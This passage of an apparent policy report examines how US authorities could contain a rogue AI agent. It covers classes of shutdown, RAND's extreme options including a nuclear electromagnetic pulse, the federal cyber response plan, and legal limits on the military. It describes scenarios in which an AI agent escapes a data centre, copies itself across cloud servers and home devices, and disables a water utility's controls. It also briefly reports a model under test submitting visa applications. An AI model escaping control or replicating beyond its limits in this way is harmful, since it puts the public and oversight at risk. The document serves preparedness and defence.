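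Stopping a swarm of agents that copy themselves across cloud servers and home devices would probably require Class 1 measures. Even agents that are not very clever would be hard to remove because of their number and spread. The water utility example would also require Class 1 measures if the cloud companies could not isolate the rented servers one by one. Gruetzemacher expects the scale to jump once an agent has escaped from one data centre, since it is unlikely to be in only two or three. He concedes that a Class 1 shutdown works only if the AI depends on infrastructure that the authorities can reach. If it has moved to home computers, closing a cloud region would disconnect thousands of businesses and leave the agent running.

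Even a small interruption to a network can have serious effects. In November 2026, officials named software patches to the Federal Aviation Administration's communications network as a likely reason aircraft had been grounded, Business Standard reported. The patches were meant to fix problems that AI had found. Gruetzemacher warns that a deliberate shutdown lasting several days could stop supply chains across a region or a whole country.

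Class 2 is for an AI that is highly capable, deeply embedded in infrastructure and actively resisting, perhaps with its own money or machines. Responders would shut down electricity and factories to keep humanity from being permanently disempowered. The shutdown would probably harm billions of people by interrupting supplies of medicine, food and water. It would be far out of proportion in the water utility example, where an agent may have stopped one utility's pumps, because cutting the electricity would stop the pumps at every utility.

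Gruetzemacher's rule for choosing a class is that the incident should threaten roughly as much damage as the containment would cause. The rule is sensible but hard to apply in the first hours, when nobody knows either figure. For Class 2 he requires extremely high confidence that the threat is real, but admits that officials may be unable to get it quickly. He also considers automatic circuit breakers generally unsuitable for Class 2, because a false alarm would be catastrophic. Yet his summary lists shutdowns in several countries as circuit breakers for that class.

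He also wants circuit breakers designed to disconnect the system automatically if the breakers themselves are compromised, which raises a similar difficulty. This is right for a laboratory testing an AI agent but could be dangerous for a hospital that uses the same data centre, unless the hospital can work without it. He therefore puts great weight on preparing food, medical and power supplies in advance, which would also make officials more willing to act.

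At Class 0, the company that owns the machines can decide for itself. At Class 1 and Class 2, a government needs the owners' cooperation or the legal power to compel them, and many of the owners may be abroad.

### Vermeer's three extreme options

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three measures that the United States might be able to take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. Vermeer assumed that a rogue AI had spread around the world, or soon would, and that it threatened human life on a large scale and the survival of the US government. The paper leaves out more local measures, such as dividing networks or cutting the power to a data centre.

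The least destructive option is to send AI tools against the rogue AI. Vermeer describes two kinds. "Digital vermin" would reproduce and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs, while a "hunter/killer AI" would search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. Defenders would have an advantage because they could give their tool whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power. But human control might restrict the tool too much for it to win, and loosening that control enough might create a second rogue AI. Vermeer considers these tools more promising than the other two options but highly speculative. Gruetzemacher thinks they would be more useful for removing a rogue AI than for containing it, because they would not immediately cut it off from anything it needs.

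An internet shutdown would aim to stop the AI from copying itself and coordinating its copies. No government has an off switch for the internet, which was built to keep working when parts of it fail. The United States would need control over network companies around the world, many of them foreign. It would have more influence over the internet's address directory, which turns website names into numbers, because nine of the twelve organisations that run the directory's top level are based there. However, people need those names far more than a capable AI does. Physically disconnecting the network would require almost unanimous agreement between countries and thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and Vermeer thinks traffic would probably find other routes even then. Even if a shutdown worked, the AI would still exist, and responders would have to organise its removal without the internet.

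The most violent option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, in which nuclear weapons explode in space and the resulting pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer thinks it would make sense only if four things were true:

- The pulse would damage enough of the equipment that the AI uses. Nobody can be sure of this without trying it, and the walls of large data centres may give them considerable protection.
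- The United States would have enough suitable weapons, since one explosion has a strong effect over only a limited area.
- The pulse would hurt the AI more than it hurt humanity's ability to fight back. An AI that survived in protected machines or backups would face people who had lost their electricity, telephones and computers.
- Other nuclear powers would not retaliate. Without warning and agreement, they would see what looked like the start of a nuclear attack.

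He thinks it extremely unlikely that all four could hold, particularly for a worldwide pulse. If officials know which data centres the AI is using, he suggests cutting the power to those instead.

Vermeer's analysis is preliminary and rests on published engineering studies, because nobody can run the experiment. Gruetzemacher was one of its two peer reviewers and builds on it, so the two papers are not fully independent. Still, the objections do not depend on a precise forecast of AI capabilities, because network operators would be spread across many countries and nuclear powers would fear an attack however capable the rogue AI was.

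### Is the most forceful responder the most useful?

In Vermeer's comparison, the more forceful options are less useful. An electromagnetic pulse, which only the armed forces could produce, has the worst prospects. As an alternative to acting alone, he prefers agreeing with partners in advance on local, regional and national measures, most of which the owners of networks and data centres would have to carry out.

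Most incidents are also likely to be far smaller than the one he imagined. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, cites scenarios modelled on past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters. Their costs range from millions of dollars to billions or more, but all the scenarios fall well below a national catastrophe. Past events may be a poor guide to a new technology, and Jackson warns that closely connected systems can fail in ways nobody foresees. He proposes making companies, infrastructure and local communities better able to absorb damage, which is mostly civil work.

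Good information can reduce the force that responders need. The Japan AI Safety Institute warns that an organisation that cannot tell how far an AI incident extends may suspend many more of its systems than necessary. In the water utility example, if the developer could identify the rented servers, cloud companies could disconnect only those. Otherwise, officials might have to choose between closing a whole cloud region and letting the agent continue.

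Force is still sometimes necessary, such as when a data centre's owner refuses to cooperate, criminals are guarding the machines, or a hostile government is sheltering the agent. Waiting for perfect information would also be a mistake if the agent is spreading quickly. Gruetzemacher describes a short period after a capable AI has escaped but before it has spread across many computers, when it still depends on machines that responders can identify. During that period, speed matters more than force, and the best-placed responder is whoever can switch those machines off, who may be an engineer at a cloud company.

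## Who leads under the existing US cyber response plan?

An engineer at a cloud company can switch off a server, but someone still has to combine what the engineer, the water utility, the police and the developer each know. The closest thing the United States has to a plan for this is its cyber incident plan, under which the FBI investigates the attacker, CISA helps the victims, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates intelligence. A coordination group brings the three agencies together but cannot give any of them orders.

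President Barack Obama created the arrangement in July 2016 with Presidential Policy Directive 41. According to MeriTalk, his homeland security adviser, Lisa Monaco, said it would help answer a question she heard too often after attacks: "who do I call for help?"

### Three lead agencies

The White House's *Presidential Policy Directive* (2016) defines a cyber incident as an event on or through a computer network that endangers computers, the information on them or the infrastructure they control. An incident is "significant" if it is likely to do demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety. Neither definition requires an attacker, so an AI agent that disables a utility's controls falls under the directive even if nobody instructed it to do so.

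The directive divides the federal response into concurrent lines of effort. Threat response covers collecting evidence, identifying who is responsible, linking related incidents and acting against the immediate threat. Asset response covers giving victims technical help and looking for others with the same weakness. Intelligence support provides both with information about the threat. Each critical industry also has a federal agency that knows it well. For water, this is the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), according to The White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016).

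| Job | Who leads | Work in the water utility example |
|---|---|---|
| Threat response | FBI, for the Department of Justice | Find out who or what disabled the controls, and whether the rented and hacked servers are connected |
| Asset response | CISA, for the Department of Homeland Security | Help the utility secure its systems; warn the owners of hacked servers |
| Intelligence support | ODNI | Find out whether a foreign state is involved |
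| The victim's own response | The utility | Keep water flowing; inform customers |
| Knowledge of the industry | EPA | Explain what the failure means for this and other water systems |
| Physical consequences | State and local emergency managers, with federal help under a separate plan | Deliver water; protect hospitals |

For a significant incident, the three lead agencies can form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group with the agency for the affected industry. The group agrees on objectives, shares information and coordinates what officials tell the public. CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* (2016), which expands on the directive, also allows companies to join voluntarily if they have an important part in the response.

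The group cannot give its member agencies orders, and each agency keeps control of its own people and equipment unless the agency heads agree otherwise. Suppose the FBI wants a hacked server left running to watch the agent, while CISA wants the server disconnected. If the two cannot agree, the dispute goes to the Cyber Response Group, a White House committee that includes the Departments of State, Defense and Commerce, the CIA and the NSA. From there it can go to the National Security Council and finally to the president, who can give both agencies an order. The server's owner might still refuse, because the directive gives federal agencies no new power over private companies.

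### When the group forms

Federal agencies rate cyber incidents from 0 to 5. The meanings below come from the 2016 plan, and the colours from the Greek news site ot.gr.

| Level | Meaning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (white) | Unsubstantiated or inconsequential | Routine |
| 1, low (green) | Unlikely to affect public safety, security, the economy or public confidence | Routine |
| 2, medium (yellow) | May affect them | Some joint work, under the 2024 draft update |
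| 3, high (orange) | Likely to have a demonstrable effect | Counts as significant; the group can form |
| 4, severe (red) | Likely to have a significant effect | As for level 3 |
| 5, emergency (black) | Imminent threat to infrastructure on a wide scale, to the government or to lives | As for level 3 |

Level 3 is the threshold for forming a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, but that rating does not usually create one by itself. The Cyber Response Group or one of the National Security Council's senior committees can order it, or two agencies that normally sit on the Cyber Response Group can request it. A coordination group must form when a significant incident hits infrastructure that the secretary of homeland security has listed because a cyber incident there could cause a regional or national catastrophe. A small town's water utility is unlikely to be on that list.

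Under the 2016 plan, the cyber centres of the three lead agencies jointly rate an incident's severity. Under CISA's draft *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), the agencies on the Cyber Response Group would decide the rating by consensus, and the National Security Council would decide if they disagreed. That would let the White House break a deadlock, but it could also draw senior officials into an argument about the rating while the agent is spreading.

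### What the Department of Defense does

By default, the Department of Defense defends its own networks, where its Cyber Command directs the threat response and the asset response. The intelligence agencies also manage incidents on their own networks. The Department of Defense is also the federal agency responsible for the security of companies that supply the armed forces, and those companies can ask it for help.

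On other networks in the United States, the department normally acts only when a lead agency asks and a Defense official approves, though the president can also direct it to help. Approval depends on what the response requires and which forces are ready and, under the 2024 draft, on the needs of other military missions. CISA could therefore ask for a military cyber team during a large incident and not get one, particularly if a foreign crisis were under way.

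Under the draft, Cyber Command may also help to identify and defend against threats that originate abroad, in circumstances set out in law and in coordination with civil authorities. In the water utility example, this could matter for the servers in three other countries, but it would matter much less for an agent that started in a US company's data centre.

A governor needs no federal request to use the National Guard, the reserve force each state shares with the federal government. Guard members trained in cyber defence could help the utility under the governor's direction.

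### A draft that never became the plan

As of December 2026, the 2016 plan still appears to be the current one. CISA (2023) expected to publish a new version by the end of 2024 but had only a draft by then. Comments on the draft closed on 14 February 2025, according to CISA's *The National Cyber Incident Response Plan (NCIRP)*. CISA's *NCIRP Background* lists the December 2016 version as current, and ot.gr, drawing on Newsweek, still called the update a draft on 28 November 2026.

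The draft keeps the same three lead agencies, so the delay has not changed who leads. But officials would go into an AI incident with a 2016 plan written before CISA existed, which assigns asset response to a Homeland Security cyber centre that later became part of CISA. The draft has clearer tables of who makes each decision and more detail on how CISA would bring companies into the response. Both versions are frameworks without step-by-step instructions, and organisations outside the federal government can choose whether to follow them.

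### The SolarWinds response

The best-known use of the coordination group began in December 2020. Hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to Orion, a network management program made by SolarWinds, and about 18,000 customers had installed them. The security company FireEye found the code while investigating a break-in on its own network. On 13 December, the day the news became public, CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to disconnect the program. By 16 December the FBI, CISA and ODNI had formed a coordination group, with support from the NSA.

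As the directive intended, the FBI investigated, CISA helped agencies and warned companies, and ODNI coordinated intelligence. On 5 January 2021 the group announced that the hackers were probably Russian. On 15 April the White House blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, and four days later it wound down the group.

In February 2021, the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, Mark Warner and Marco Rubio, wrote to the heads of ODNI, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, calling the response disjointed and disorganized. The directive had supplied three lead agencies, but the senators asked for a clear leader. The White House replied that Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser for cyber, was already leading the response.

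The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the response in January 2022. Agencies told the auditors that a central forum had improved their coordination with each other and with companies. They also said that sharing information was often slow and difficult, and that some agencies had not kept the data investigators needed.

SolarWinds was a fairly easy test of the plan. The attacker was a foreign intelligence service, which suited the roles of the FBI and ODNI, and it was stealing information, so states did not have to handle a physical emergency such as a loss of drinking water. Even so, CISA's order to disconnect Orion bound only federal civilian agencies, while thousands of other customers received only advice. In the water utility example, most of the 10,000 servers would belong to organisations that would also receive only advice.

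### The first day in the water utility example

The plan has no timetable for the first day, so the hours here are only illustrative.

In the first hour, the utility's staff lose their screens and start working the pumps by hand where they can. The utility leads its own response. It can call CISA, the FBI or the EPA, but it may have no duty to call CISA yet. The pending 72-hour reporting rule would cover water systems, according to Federal News Network's *CISA revives push toward long-awaited cyber incident reporting rules* (2026), but that deadline would fall long after the first day.

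**Hours 1 to 3.** The utility calls its local FBI office. Under the directive, the first federal agency to learn of an incident must rapidly tell the others, so the FBI soon tells CISA and the EPA. CISA offers to send specialists, but they generally go on site only if the utility asks or agrees. Meanwhile, a cloud company tells CISA about a strange customer who is renting servers very quickly, but nobody has connected this report to the utility's.

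Between hours 3 and 8, officials have to rate the severity of what they see. They might give the utility's failure a 2 or a 3, and the rented servers a 1. They can rate related incidents together, but finding the link is part of threat response, which the FBI has only just begun. If nobody finds it, officials may rate both incidents too low to form the group that would help them find it. CISA and the EPA could get around this by agreeing that the utility's failure is significant and having their departments request the group.

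**Between hours 8 and 14**, the group meets. CISA sends technical warnings to companies in twelve states and to its counterparts in the three other countries. The FBI contacts foreign police through its staff at US embassies, and the State Department handles the diplomacy. Somebody recognises the developer's agent in a server log, and the group invites the developer to join. The developer's engineers can now stop the copies on its machines and help identify the rest.

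**Hour 14 to 24.** The town's storage tanks are running low. The governor opens the state's emergency operations centre, calls out the National Guard and asks for federal disaster aid. A second coordination group, led by emergency managers, handles the physical effects, and the cyber group has to combine with it. CISA may also need money from a special response fund, which the secretary of homeland security can open by declaring a significant incident, but only after finding that other resources are likely to fall short. This declaration is separate from the severity rating.

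By the end of the day, the plan has brought most of the right people together. How well it works after that depends on what caused the incident.

### If the source is a US company

The plan has roles for victims, attackers and companies that help. The developer could fit all three, because it may have lost control of its own machines, its agent is doing the damage, and its engineers know best how to stop the agent.

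Officials would have to decide whether to treat the developer as a victim or a suspect. Federal responders generally leave it to an affected organisation to notify other companies and the public. If they treated the developer as a victim, they might let it decide when the owners of hacked servers learn about its AI agent. If the FBI treated it as a suspect, the developer's lawyers might stop its engineers from talking to CISA when CISA most needed them. The directive sensibly asks responders to balance the investigation against public safety and a quick recovery, but it doesn't rank these goals.

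The plan also does not make clear when the agent may run again. The federal agency that owns a system decides whether to restart it, and in wider incidents it hears from the lead agencies first. A private developer would normally decide for itself, unless a regulator or a court had the power to stop it.

### If there is no attacker

The directive gives threat response to the Department of Justice because significant incidents often involve at least the possibility of a foreign state. In a control incident, nobody instructed the agent to do the harm, so that reason does not apply. The FBI could still preserve evidence, find other victims and establish whether anyone had broken the law. But threat response also includes action against the immediate threat, so the FBI would lead the effort to stop the agent, even though the developer would understand the agent far better than the FBI did.

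The FBI is still a reasonable choice on the first day, when nobody yet knows whether a criminal or a foreign government is involved, and evidence lost in the first hours may be impossible to recover. But if the evidence later points increasingly to a fault in the model, the plan has no step for passing the lead on stopping the agent from the FBI to an agency that knows more about AI.

NIST's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would be an obvious source of that knowledge, but it has no defined seat in the coordination group. NIST's parent department, Commerce, sits on the Cyber Response Group, which deals with policy. The coordination group can invite any agency it needs. However, agencies that regularly take part must have a trained senior executive and procedures ready for a large incident, and an agency invited during an incident may have neither.

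*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington national security think tank CNAS, proposed making CAISI the lead for AI risks across the federal government, with enough money to do the job. This would put technical knowledge near the centre of the response. It would not by itself provide CAISI with investigators or teams that can rebuild a utility's network, so the FBI and CISA would still have to do most of the field work.

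### When the water stops

The 2024 draft covers only the cyber part of an incident. Emergency managers handle the effects on people and physical infrastructure under the broader national system for disasters, and the directive's annex requires the two sides to combine. The division suits their skills, since CISA's specialists remove malicious code and emergency managers deliver supplies such as bottled water. But each side needs information from the other. Emergency managers have to know whether the pumps will be back in hours or days, and CISA has to know which systems the town needs first.

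The severity scales for cyber incidents and disaster relief run in opposite directions. The worst cyber incident is a level 5, while the federal centre that coordinates disaster relief calls its worst emergency a level 1, so "level 1" could mean either a minor cyber incident or a catastrophe.

Each state is also responsible for its own cyber response plan, and according to CISA's draft, no single model fits them all. In the example, the agent is on servers in twelve states, but only one has lost a water system. That state's governor may want everything possible disconnected immediately, while the other eleven governors may worry about the businesses that use the servers. A coordination group can bring officials from these states into the discussion, but it cannot overrule a governor on matters of state authority.

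### The AI Action Plan and CISA's capacity

The Trump administration took up some of these problems in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. It asked NIST to work with AI and cybersecurity companies to make sure that response standards and response teams' equipment covered AI. The most visible result so far is the joint guidance of October 2026. In November, NIST was still planning changes to its main incident manual.

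The administration also wanted CISA to revise the playbooks that federal agencies follow in a cyber incident, so that security chiefs would consult AI officials and CAISI where appropriate. It planned a centre for companies and government to share information about AI security threats. In November 2025, CNAS was still recommending that AI companies help revise the playbooks and have a place in the new centre, which suggests that neither the revision nor the centre was complete. CNAS called the Action Plan an ambitious but high-level foundation, with open questions about implementation and legal authority. None of these measures settled who would lead the response to an AI incident.

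The plan relies on CISA to send out specialists, warn companies and bring industry into the response at the same time. In the water utility example, it would be helping one utility while trying to reach the owners of thousands of servers. CISA would have to do this with far fewer people. Cuts have affected roughly a third of its staff, according to Nextgov reporting cited in The Vanguard USA's *CISA 2030 strategy drops all-hazards, orders service review* (2026), and the agency still has only an acting director.

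In its new strategy, published on 26 October 2026, CISA promises faster responses and more joint exercises. The strategy also gives the agency a role in coordinating the security of super intelligence, according to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out of US critical infrastructure* (2026). CISA has until 25 December to begin reviewing which of its services to keep, and has not announced which will get fewer resources.

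The strategy commits CISA to "deprioritize threat-agnostic, all-hazards approaches", meaning preparation for any serious disruption whatever its cause, and to concentrate on the infrastructure whose loss would do the most damage. Much of the strategy is about finding and removing hostile intruders. This is an understandable choice for an agency with fewer staff and capable foreign opponents, but the change could matter a good deal for AI incidents. A control incident has no hostile intruder behind it, and a small town's water utility may not be a high national priority.

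## What does it mean that the US intelligence chief now leads on AI?

In October 2026, President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating federal AI policy. In November he also gave Clayton temporary charge of the White House cyber office. Clayton can now bring together most of the officials a national response would need, but none of his three jobs lets him command that response, and the FBI and CISA still lead their own parts of it.

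### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, five days after six technology companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. The force is a committee chaired by Clayton. Its vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. All four report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). None of them comes from the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department.

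Trump gave the group the broad job of coordinating the government's dealings with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. His announcement did not specify what authority the group would have, as El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* pointed out.

The force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that this started the 120-day period for its work, which would end on 12 February 2027. The White House established the group itself for only 120 days, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Unless Trump extends it, the body that coordinates federal AI policy could cease to exist just after making its policy recommendations.

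### How the charter deals with incidents

The White House has released few details, so the best accounts of the charter come from the press. Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the force will review how the government learns of breaches, hacks and other AI incidents, then recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing powers.

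Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* adds that the force will consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards. It will also look at risks to finance, energy, transport, agriculture, emergency services and the water supply. Its report to Trump is due to cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from overregulation.

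The force is limited to existing powers. It can propose that agencies share reports faster or agree on who calls a developer, but its charter cannot create a legal duty to report. Members did not discuss new laws or rules at their first meeting, Stan reports, citing a White House account. Clayton has said the group will also consider what Congress could do.

The leaders divided the work among three committees. Michael leads the committee on reporting and response, Kupor the one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson the one on law enforcement and responsibility. Clayton said the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. A separate study of AI's risks was assigned to the president's science advisers, led by David Sacks, Trump's previous AI adviser.

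The choice of Michael puts a Pentagon official in charge of designing the government's early-warning system for AI incidents. The White House wants this system to cover "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues". A jailbreak is a trick that makes a model ignore its safeguards. The named examples are mainly attacks on AI systems, so a control incident would have to come under "other issues". The group evidently cares about control incidents too, because the first case it took up involved an Anthropic model under test that had submitted visa applications.

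Before the meeting, the four leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification, inadequate corrective action or a failure to take responsibility. This was a fair complaint after OpenAI had taken 30 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, but the leaders did not define "late". Companies already report to several agencies, and Michael's system could add another report unless it combines them.

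### Legal protection for companies that share information

A company that reports voluntarily takes a legal risk, because a victim might use its report in a lawsuit. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces this risk for companies that share technical signs of a cyber threat, such as the address of a malicious server. The Act expired after ten years, on 30 September 2025. Congress renewed it several weeks later, but only for a few months, so companies have had little assurance that the protection will last.

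The act also suits cyberattacks better than control incidents. It protects a company that shares the code an intruder used, but it is less clear that it protects a developer that shares its agent's reasoning, its own internal messages and records of its decision to let a test continue. Responders would need those records to understand what the agent was doing, but they may reveal more about the developer's mistakes than about the threat.

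### What a director of national intelligence can order

Congress created the post in 2004, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, to get the intelligence agencies to work together. Under the National Security Act, the director sets priorities for what the agencies collect and analyse, draws up the budget for national intelligence programmes and advises the president. In the water utility example, Clayton could tell the NSA and the CIA to prioritise finding out whether a foreign government was behind the agent.

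His control over the agencies is weaker than this may suggest. The NSA is part of the Department of Defense, and its head also answers to the defense secretary. Project 2025's *Mandate for Leadership*, a conservative policy blueprint, criticizes Congress for denying the director control over the budgets of the whole intelligence community and for giving him no explicit power to direct the CIA. It reports that Robert Gates, President George W. Bush's first choice for the job, turned it down because of these weaknesses.

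Clayton wants the office to do less. At his confirmation hearing in July, he compared it to a board of directors that settles disputes and sets strategy for the other agencies. MeriTalk's *Clayton Says ODNI Should Act as 'Board of Directors' Over Intel Community* quotes him as saying that where the office had moved into operations, "it probably should pull back, because it's difficult to be both operations and oversight".

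The office is also shrinking. By August 2025 it had lost nearly 30% of its staff. It then merged its Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center into other parts of the organisation. Under the 2016 cyber directive, that centre was supposed to carry out the office's part of a response. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand urged Clayton to restore it, but he promised only to assess whether the work needed more resources.

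### The White House cyber office

Trump fired the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, in November, after technical failures hit airlines, banks and widely used software. He first named Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, as acting director, then decided to nominate her as permanent director. She cannot serve as acting director while the Senate considers her nomination, according to a White House official quoted in MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*. The official confirmed on 23 November that Clayton would fill in, with Davies as a senior adviser.

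This job is closer to incident response than his others. Lawfare's *How the President Can Shape the Role and Oversight* explains that the law requires the national cyber director to lead in coordinating the response to significant cyber incidents and to prepare the government's plans for them. However, the president must approve the plans, and the director cannot force other agencies to follow them.

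The table applies Clayton's three jobs to the water utility example.

| Job | What Clayton could do | What he could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Director of national intelligence | Have the agencies look for a foreign hand; combine their findings for the president | Direct the FBI's criminal investigation |
| Chair of the Super Intelligence Force | Bring senior officials and the developer together; propose better reporting | Order CISA, the utility or the developer to act |
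| Acting national cyber director | Coordinate the federal response and check it against the plan | Make an agency follow the plan |

### Two early cases

Clayton was prominent in the government's response to the November failures. On 18 November he told lawmakers that the failures seemed to come from unrelated technical problems and system updates. Sky News Arabia, citing Axios, reports that he went on three television programmes the following Sunday to explain them, and that he declined to discuss reported cyberattacks on the FBI and the Department of Agriculture. His access to intelligence meant he could tell the public with some authority that no foreign state was behind the failures. The organisations that ran the systems were responsible for repairing them.

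On 2 December, the cyber office, the NSA and CISA announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in use. The agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", but The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) notes that they did not identify the affected systems. The same day, the NSA told the owners of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026) reports that the NSA's guidance listed encryption methods to remove, including some that websites commonly use.

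Coordination seems to have worked reasonably well in this case. The companies told the government before anyone reported harm, and the agencies assessed the discoveries with them and agreed on a public message. But the agencies didn't have to stop anyone or overrule one another.

### Why choose the intelligence chief?

Clayton points to competition with other countries. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) quotes him telling the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high." He argued that falling behind would increase the risks from America's adversaries, while leading would make those risks easier to address. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports that he had already called AI a "national security issue" and rejected a pause because other countries would continue. This argument supports putting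 a security official in charge of AI strategy, but it has little bearing on who should stop a US company's AI agent from damaging a US water utility.

Clayton's access to intelligence is a better argument for his role in incidents. US intelligence agencies have sought a larger part in evaluating advanced models because the models pose risks to cybersecurity and national security, according to Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI*, which cites the Washington Post. Clayton's access would help most on the first day of an incident, when officials do not yet know whether a foreign state is involved.

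Clayton is also more senior than Sacks was, so department heads are more likely to respond to him. Sacks was a temporary government employee who advised on policy, while Clayton holds a cabinet-level post. Scripps News' *Jay Clayton set to be tapped as administration's new AI czar* notes that the Senate confirmed him, by 51 votes to 47, to oversee all national intelligence programmes.

Clayton is also a former federal prosecutor and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets. He has suggested that AI oversight could develop the way some financial oversight did, with regulators and companies working out risk models together. His experience in those roles may be as useful as his access to secrets, although the Super Intelligence Force, unlike financial regulators, cannot punish companies that ignore it.

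### Objections to the appointment

The appointment gives the head of foreign intelligence a role in domestic affairs. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes Clayton as leading broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. An AI agent's logs may contain customers' messages and documents, and companies may hesitate to send these to a body under an intelligence chief. The fear of surveillance is reasonable, but the appointment does not give Clayton new powers to spy on Americans. The National Security Act bars the director from ordering electronic surveillance under the main foreign intelligence surveillance law unless another law or an executive order authorizes it.

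Secrecy is a more immediate problem. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy and security researcher Soghoian (2026) complains that the public had to work from "analysis and breadcrumbs" in the encryption case. NIST, which sets the civilian encryption standards, waited until late on 3 December to publish a short statement without technical details. The most useful information came from the NSA, which Soghoian says many cryptographers regard as a malicious actor. He understands that the experts who know more have had to promise secrecy.

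Soghoian criticizes how the discoveries were handled, but he does not blame Clayton's appointment. There was also a good reason to withhold details, since naming a weak encryption method could help criminals before anyone had replaced it. The case for secrecy would be weaker in the water utility example, because the owners of hacked servers could not look for the agent unless somebody told them what it looked like, and a secret warning would be useless to most of them.

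**Clayton has too many jobs.** Yeni Safak's *Trump names Jay Clayton acting national cyber director* lists his responsibility for 18 intelligence agencies, the AI task force and now the cyber office. Besides adding to his workload, these roles conflict. As acting cyber director, he is supposed to make sure that agencies follow the national response plan, but his own intelligence office is one of the three lead agencies under that plan, so he would have to judge its work during an emergency. He and Cairncross were also supposed to lead the working group on the White House accord together, and he is now doing Cairncross's job. Davies' confirmation would solve much of these problems.

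Two Democratic members of Congress object that the force has too little power. According to the Hindustan Times, Lori Trahan told CNN that it lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress, and Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce real protection or only publicity. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies have since agreed, at a meeting on 3 December, to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The controls should help prevent models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. These steps are more than publicity if the companies carry them out, but the accord is voluntary, and the announced deadlines do not settle who would direct a response if the controls failed.

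### Policy coordination without incident command

The appointment largely settles who coordinates AI policy, at least until February. Agencies that disagree about reporting rules or the accord now have an obvious person to take the dispute to.

The intelligence chief's lead role on AI leaves incident command unsettled and may add new confusion. Under the 2016 plan, a dispute between the FBI and CISA can go up through White House committees to the president. Officials might now take it to Clayton instead, because he chairs the AI task force, runs the cyber office and has direct access to Trump. He could probably get a quick decision, but it is unclear from the published accounts of the charter whether his task force replaces any part of the 2016 procedure.

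Trump could change this without a new law. Lawfare notes that a president can delegate presidential authority to the national cyber director, so Trump could let Clayton, and later Davies, settle disputes between federal agencies during an AI incident. Even then, neither could order a private company to switch off its servers unless another law gave the president that power.

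## What may US soldiers and intelligence agencies lawfully do at home?

US soldiers may help civil authorities at home in many ways, but they generally may not search or seize private property or make civilians obey them. Intelligence agencies may advise a victim who wants their help, but they generally need a foreign target before they can search American computers for an AI agent. The FBI has the most useful power over such an agent, because a judge can let the FBI delete malicious software from private machines without the owners' permission. Most of these powers require a criminal, a foreign power or a rebel to act against, and a control incident may involve none of these.

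### The Posse Comitatus Act

The Posse Comitatus Act makes it a crime to use the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force or Space Force to help enforce the law, except where the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly authorises it. Congress passed the act, which at first covered only the army, in the 1870s, as federal troops left the formerly rebellious southern states. According to the National Constitution Center's *Explaining the two historical acts in the National Guard controversy*, the aim was to make it hard for federal forces to keep enforcing criminal law there. A posse comitatus was a group of men whom a sheriff called out to help him enforce the law.

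Courts have mainly asked whether soldiers took a direct part in police work or exercised compulsory power over civilians. Soldiers therefore may not raid a data centre or arrest its owner. Other laws let them lend equipment, train police, give expert advice and pass on information they collect in their normal work. In the water utility example, an Army cyber team could teach FBI investigators to recognise the AI agent in a server's logs, but the FBI would have to obtain the logs itself.

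Prosecutors rarely bring charges under the Posse Comitatus Act. The Congressional Research Service's *The Posse Comitatus Act and Related Matters* (2018) reports that the government has occasionally been unable to use evidence, or has lost a criminal case, because of a violation, but that the armed forces comply mostly out of self-restraint. That restraint could matter a good deal on the first day of an incident, because a commander whose lawyers are unsure will probably wait for an answer.

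An older Congressional Research Service summary lists exceptions for disaster relief and technical support to police. Congress has also let the attorney general ask for military help in emergencies that involve nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. That power would not cover an emergency in which an AI agent had stopped a town's pumps.

### The Insurrection Act

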